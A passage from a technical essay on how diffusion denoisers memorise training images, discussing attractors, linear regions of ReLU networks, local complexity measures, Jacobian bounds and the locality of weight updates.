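For SiLU this is 1.24 at $v=2$ and 0.27 at $v=-1$. The network can fit the example perfectly in both cases, but the example is an attractor only at $v=-1$.

For a ReLU unit that is on, the ratio is exactly 1, whatever $v$ is. This is because scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, which is true of any bias-free ReLU network. If such a network returns a picture unchanged, it also returns every brighter and darker copy unchanged. A slightly brightened copy therefore never moves back to the original, so the picture isn't an attractor in the strict sense.

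Attractors don't require piecewise linearity either. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found them in every setting where training reached a low enough error, both with ReLU (presumably in networks with constants) and with several smooth activation functions. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (2020) analyses very wide networks with another smooth activation function and finds attractors there too, although with several training examples, whether they form depends on the length of the inputs.

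When applied once to an unseen digit, one of the digit autoencoders returned something close to the same digit, as if it had learned to reproduce digits in general. But applying it repeatedly led to a training digit. The output and local map at one input therefore don't show which basin the input is in.

Diffusion models complicate this further because the denoiser changes with the noise level. At a fixed noise level, even a denoiser that generalises perfectly can have an attractor. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the best denoiser at $\sigma=0.5$ is $0.8y$. Applying it repeatedly takes every input to 0, which is the population mean and need not be a training example. During ordinary generation, the noise level falls, so the samples don't all collapse to the mean. An eigenvalue below 1 is therefore evidence of memorisation only if the attractor is a training image.

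### From a local map to the small network

The strongest support for the premise that large denoisers are approximately piecewise linear is Chen and colleagues' finding that tangents stay accurate over long steps. The main objection is that heavy noise makes almost any denoiser pass that test. Zhang and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues, Lukoianov and colleagues, and Wang and Vastola, all of whom mainly compare trained denoisers with one linear map per noise level. Wang and Vastola's mixtures are closer to the premise because they have a different map for each cluster.

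A function can be nearly linear around every input without having distinct linear pieces, just as a circle looks almost straight up close but has no straight segments. One could test which description fits a denoiser by computing its Jacobian at closely spaced points along a path. If the denoiser is approximately piecewise linear, the Jacobian should stay nearly constant over long stretches and change quickly between them. If the denoiser curves steadily throughout, the Jacobian should change gradually, and any division of the input space into linear regions is chosen by whoever describes it.

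The next premise is that the denoiser resembles the small ReLU network near a given input. If this only concerns the local map, it is almost guaranteed to hold. Near its training data, each piece of the small network is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The best possible denoiser's Jacobian has the same properties, because it is a covariance matrix divided by $\sigma^2$. With enough units, weights of the small network's form can produce any such matrix. A match at one input therefore gives no information about which units produce the map or whether those units are active elsewhere.

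Activations are better evidence because they depend on the units themselves. Zhang and colleagues found a few very large activations at copied images in three large models, as in the small network. But when the small network has memorised its whole training set, it also has concentrated activations for faces outside that set, because each one activates the few stored faces it resembles. Concentrated activations may therefore mean that an input is near stored examples without being a copy. Zhang and colleagues describe the activations in the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 as "more elusive", probably because of components such as its normalisation layers.

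Between stored images, the small network can differ greatly from the empirical denoiser. In its memorising form, each column is shorter than 1 and every two columns have a negative inner product. From this one can show that no singular value of its Jacobian ever reaches 2. The nonzero eigenvalues of the Jacobian are those of the matrix $G$ of inner products between the active columns. Write

$$G = D - N,$$

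where $D$ is diagonal with entries below 1 and $N$ has no negative entries. Since $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, every eigenvalue of $N$ must be below 1 in absolute value, so every eigenvalue of $G$ is below 2.

The empirical denoiser has no such limit. Halfway between two training images at distance 10, the largest singular value of its Jacobian at $\sigma=1$ was 25. In places like this, a small change in the input can decide which image the denoiser returns. Trained networks are smoother than the empirical denoiser, so they may be much less steep. Still, Zhang and colleagues computed their Jacobians near finished copies, so their comparison can't show whether the small network also describes how a sample reaches a copy.

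### Where the regions lie around training data

If a memorised neighbourhood were a linear region, one might expect an unusually large region around each copied image. The best measurements of region density come from classifiers. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) estimate how many regions surround an input in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. They usually choose 25 random perpendicular directions and step a distance of 0.005 both ways along each, which gives 50 points. They then count the units that are on at some of these points and off at others, and call this count the local complexity.

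During training, the count usually fell at first, then rose around both training and unseen images until the network fitted its training set, and fell again much later. In a network with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, this final drop began after about 10,000 of 100,000 steps. By then the boundaries were moving away from the images and gathering where the network's answer changes from one digit to another. Around the same time, the network became harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the input.

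Balestriero and colleagues show the same process on a plane through three training digits. After the network fitted its training set, they continued training for about 37 times as long. The part of the plane they examined then had half as many regions, nearly all of them close to the boundary between answers.

Humayun and colleagues also gave the digits random labels, which a network can only memorise. When they used more digits, the number of linear regions around the training images rose for longer and fell later. With correct labels, more digits made the network robust sooner. In these classifiers, therefore, having more to memorise kept many small regions around the training images for longer. Large regions appeared around training images late in training, in networks that also classified unseen images well.

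The pattern was similar with the smooth activation function GELU, for which the count uses the sign of each unit's input. But the count kept rising in one large classifier that used batch normalisation, which keeps boundaries close to the training data.

Denoisers have no decision boundary, so these results carry over only by analogy. In the two-point example, with training points $-1$ and 1 and $\sigma=0.5$, the empirical denoiser $\tanh(4y)$ is almost flat at both points and bends most sharply at about $\pm0.16$. A ReLU network that approximates it therefore needs most of its region boundaries between the training points and few near them. The best denoiser for Gaussian data is a straight line, which needs no boundaries. These examples suggest that a memorised point and a generalised one can both lie in large regions and differ only in the maps on those regions.

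The regions are also very small compared with the noise. Noise of $\sigma=0.2$ typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 11. This is more than 2,000 times the step of 0.005 that Humayun and colleagues used on a classifier for the same images, although the pixel scales may differ. If a denoiser's regions are similarly dense, the noisy versions of one training image will fall in a very large number of them. A neighbourhood where the denoiser returns a copy would then have to consist of many regions with similar maps.

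### Three measures called local complexity

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, replace the count with a density that has a formula. They add a little Gaussian noise to each unit's threshold and ask how much boundary passes near an input $x$ on average. The density is approximately

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla z_i(x)\|\;\rho_i(z_i(x))\big],$$

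where the sum includes the units that affect the output at $x$. Here $z_i(x)$ is the value that unit $i$ compares with its threshold, and $\rho_i$ is the probability density of the noisy threshold. For a unit that compares $x$ itself with a threshold of 0, and threshold noise of standard deviation 0.1, the density is about 4 at $x=0$ and 0.04 at $x=0.3$. Averaging over the data distribution gives their local complexity.

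They prove that boundaries are sparse when the Jacobians of the hidden layers have low rank, provided the units' inputs don't change too steeply. They also prove that, under some conditions, low complexity forces the network's average slope over the data to be small. In a network trained on 1,000 digits, complexity and average slope fell together late in training as robustness improved. On other data, the relationships were less simple.

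The first of these results, even combined with the low-rank Jacobians at copied images, doesn't show that copies lie in large linear regions. The bounds are for averages over the whole distribution and for networks with a single output, so they can't be used to compare one image with another. One could make that comparison by evaluating the density separately at copied and new images in a ReLU denoiser. Patel and Montúfar leave the link between local complexity and generalisation to future work.

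*Geometric Decoupling* (2026), which builds on earlier work by Humayun and others, uses "local complexity" to mean how fast the leading direction, the input direction that most affects the output, rotates as the input moves. This can also be measured in smooth networks, which have no region boundaries. The function $|x|$ has a boundary at zero but only one input direction, so its leading direction never rotates. The leading direction can also rotate a lot when the map barely changes, if the map's two largest singular values are nearly equal.

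### Shared weights and local updates

Zhang and colleagues prove the premise about separate blocks for well-separated clusters, and training produced similar blocks from different random starting weights. The strongest objection is that real images overlap, and when images overlapped, the memorising network no longer had one unit per example.

The last premise, that a large network's pieces are separate enough, is harder to judge. Real models produce both copies and new images, which shows that their pieces are separate enough for both behaviours, but not that the behaviours use separate blocks of units.

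Continuity only weakly constrains how much the Jacobian can change over long distances. The maps of neighbouring regions must agree where they meet, so the Jacobian can change only by a rank-one matrix at each boundary. But by Hanin and Rolnick's estimate, a typical line through the input space of a network with 10,000 units crosses roughly 10,000 boundaries. For CIFAR-10 images, 3,072 suitable rank-one changes are enough to turn any Jacobian into any other.

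Shared weights are a more serious problem, since storing one image could disturb the network's output elsewhere. In *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, Vaintrob conjectures that many weight updates have a significant effect on only a few similar examples. The argument starts from a function that is the largest of several linear functions, such as

$$f(x)=\max(-x-1,\ 0,\ x-1).$$

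Raising the last of these by 0.1 changes $f$ only where $x>0.9$, because one of the others is larger everywhere else. If training mostly adjusts pieces like these, a network can memorise something about a small group of examples without changing much else. Vaintrob's example is a language model learning to complete "Barack" with "Obama".

This tentative conjecture is one of four assumptions behind a broader account of why linear regression predicts so much about neural networks. Vaintrob is not confident in that account but believes the assumptions much more strongly. Vaintrob also calls this view of learning somewhat shallow, and expects there to be more diffuse updates, which teach a network general structure, and a continuous range between the two kinds.

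Whether an update stays local depends on which other inputs use the same units. In the earlier example with three units, the unit that stores the duplicate at $(3,0,0)$ is off for the cluster around $(-3,0,0)$. Lengthening its column by 1% raises the first coordinate of the output by about 0.06 at the duplicate and doesn't change the output at the cluster. But the unit is on at the input $(3,4,0)$ and receives the same value as at the duplicate, so the first coordinate also rises by about 0.06 there. Photographs are more like the duplicate and $(3,4,0)$, because the inner product of two images with pixel values from 0 to 1 is never negative. Later layers could still separate the photographs.

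The large network also uses the same weights at every noise level, whereas Zhang and colleagues train a separate small network for each. In the large network, an update that helps store an image at one noise level can therefore affect other images at other levels.

One can measure this coupling directly. Let $\theta$ be the list of all weights. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ on example $A$, whose loss is $L_A$, changes the output at another input $B$ by about

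$$\Delta f(B) \approx -\eta\;\frac{\partial f(B)}{\partial\theta}\left(\frac{\partial f(A)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_f L_A.$$

If updates on copied images are local, this change should be large for noisy versions of the same image and close to zero for most other images. Updates on images that the model doesn't copy should affect a wider range of images. A network could pass this test without being piecewise linear, because the formula uses only derivatives.

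### The same conclusion without linear regions

A completely smooth denoiser can memorise in one place and generalise in another. Suppose half the data sit exactly at 3 and the other half come from a Gaussian with mean $-3$ and variance 1. At $\sigma=0.5$, the best denoiser is

$$f(y)=3\,w(y)+\big(1-w(y)\big)\big(-3+0.8(y+3)\big),$$

where $w(y)$ is the probability that the clean value is 3. Near $y=3$ the slope is almost zero and the denoiser returns the stored value. Near $y=-3$ the slope is 0.8 and it keeps most of the variation in its input. The two behaviours meet at about $y=1.07$, where the slope reaches about 7.9. This function has no linear regions anywhere, so piecewise linearity isn't necessary for the conclusion.

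Merger and Goldt compare a point's local coverage with the number of training images. They don't use linear regions either, and they assume nothing about activation functions. They can interpret a prompt as restricting which training images count, which leaves fewer neighbours to blend and makes copying more likely. An account based only on where the linear regions lie would also have to explain how the prompt changes the map.

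However, coverage doesn't explain how the network's weights produce a copy, and it requires a way to measure distance between images, perhaps in learned features instead of pixels. Local linear maps could help here. If a map $J$ describes how part of the network responds near two images $x$ and $x'$, a natural distance between them is

$$\|J(x-x')\|.$$

For example, the points $(0,0)$ and $(10,1)$ are about 10 apart, but if the map ignores the first coordinate, the distance falls to 1. Two photographs that differ mainly in background brightness could be close neighbours in this sense, even if their pixel values are far apart.

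Radhakrishnan and colleagues' work on autoencoders shows that the right distance is not obvious. They trained one network on six points in the plane, and its basins of attraction did not match the areas closest to each point. Another, trained on the 500 ImageNet pictures, recovered damaged images about as often as a search for the nearest training picture did. They conjecture that in high dimensions the basins may be closely related to the areas closest to each training example.

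One could test whether linear regions play a role of their own by training a small ReLU denoiser on data with some duplicated images and mapping its regions exactly on planes through copied and new images. If Zhang and colleagues' mechanism applies, the denoiser should stop copying where the units that store the duplicate switch off. If the change instead accumulates across many unrelated region boundaries, a smooth description would fit the network just as well.
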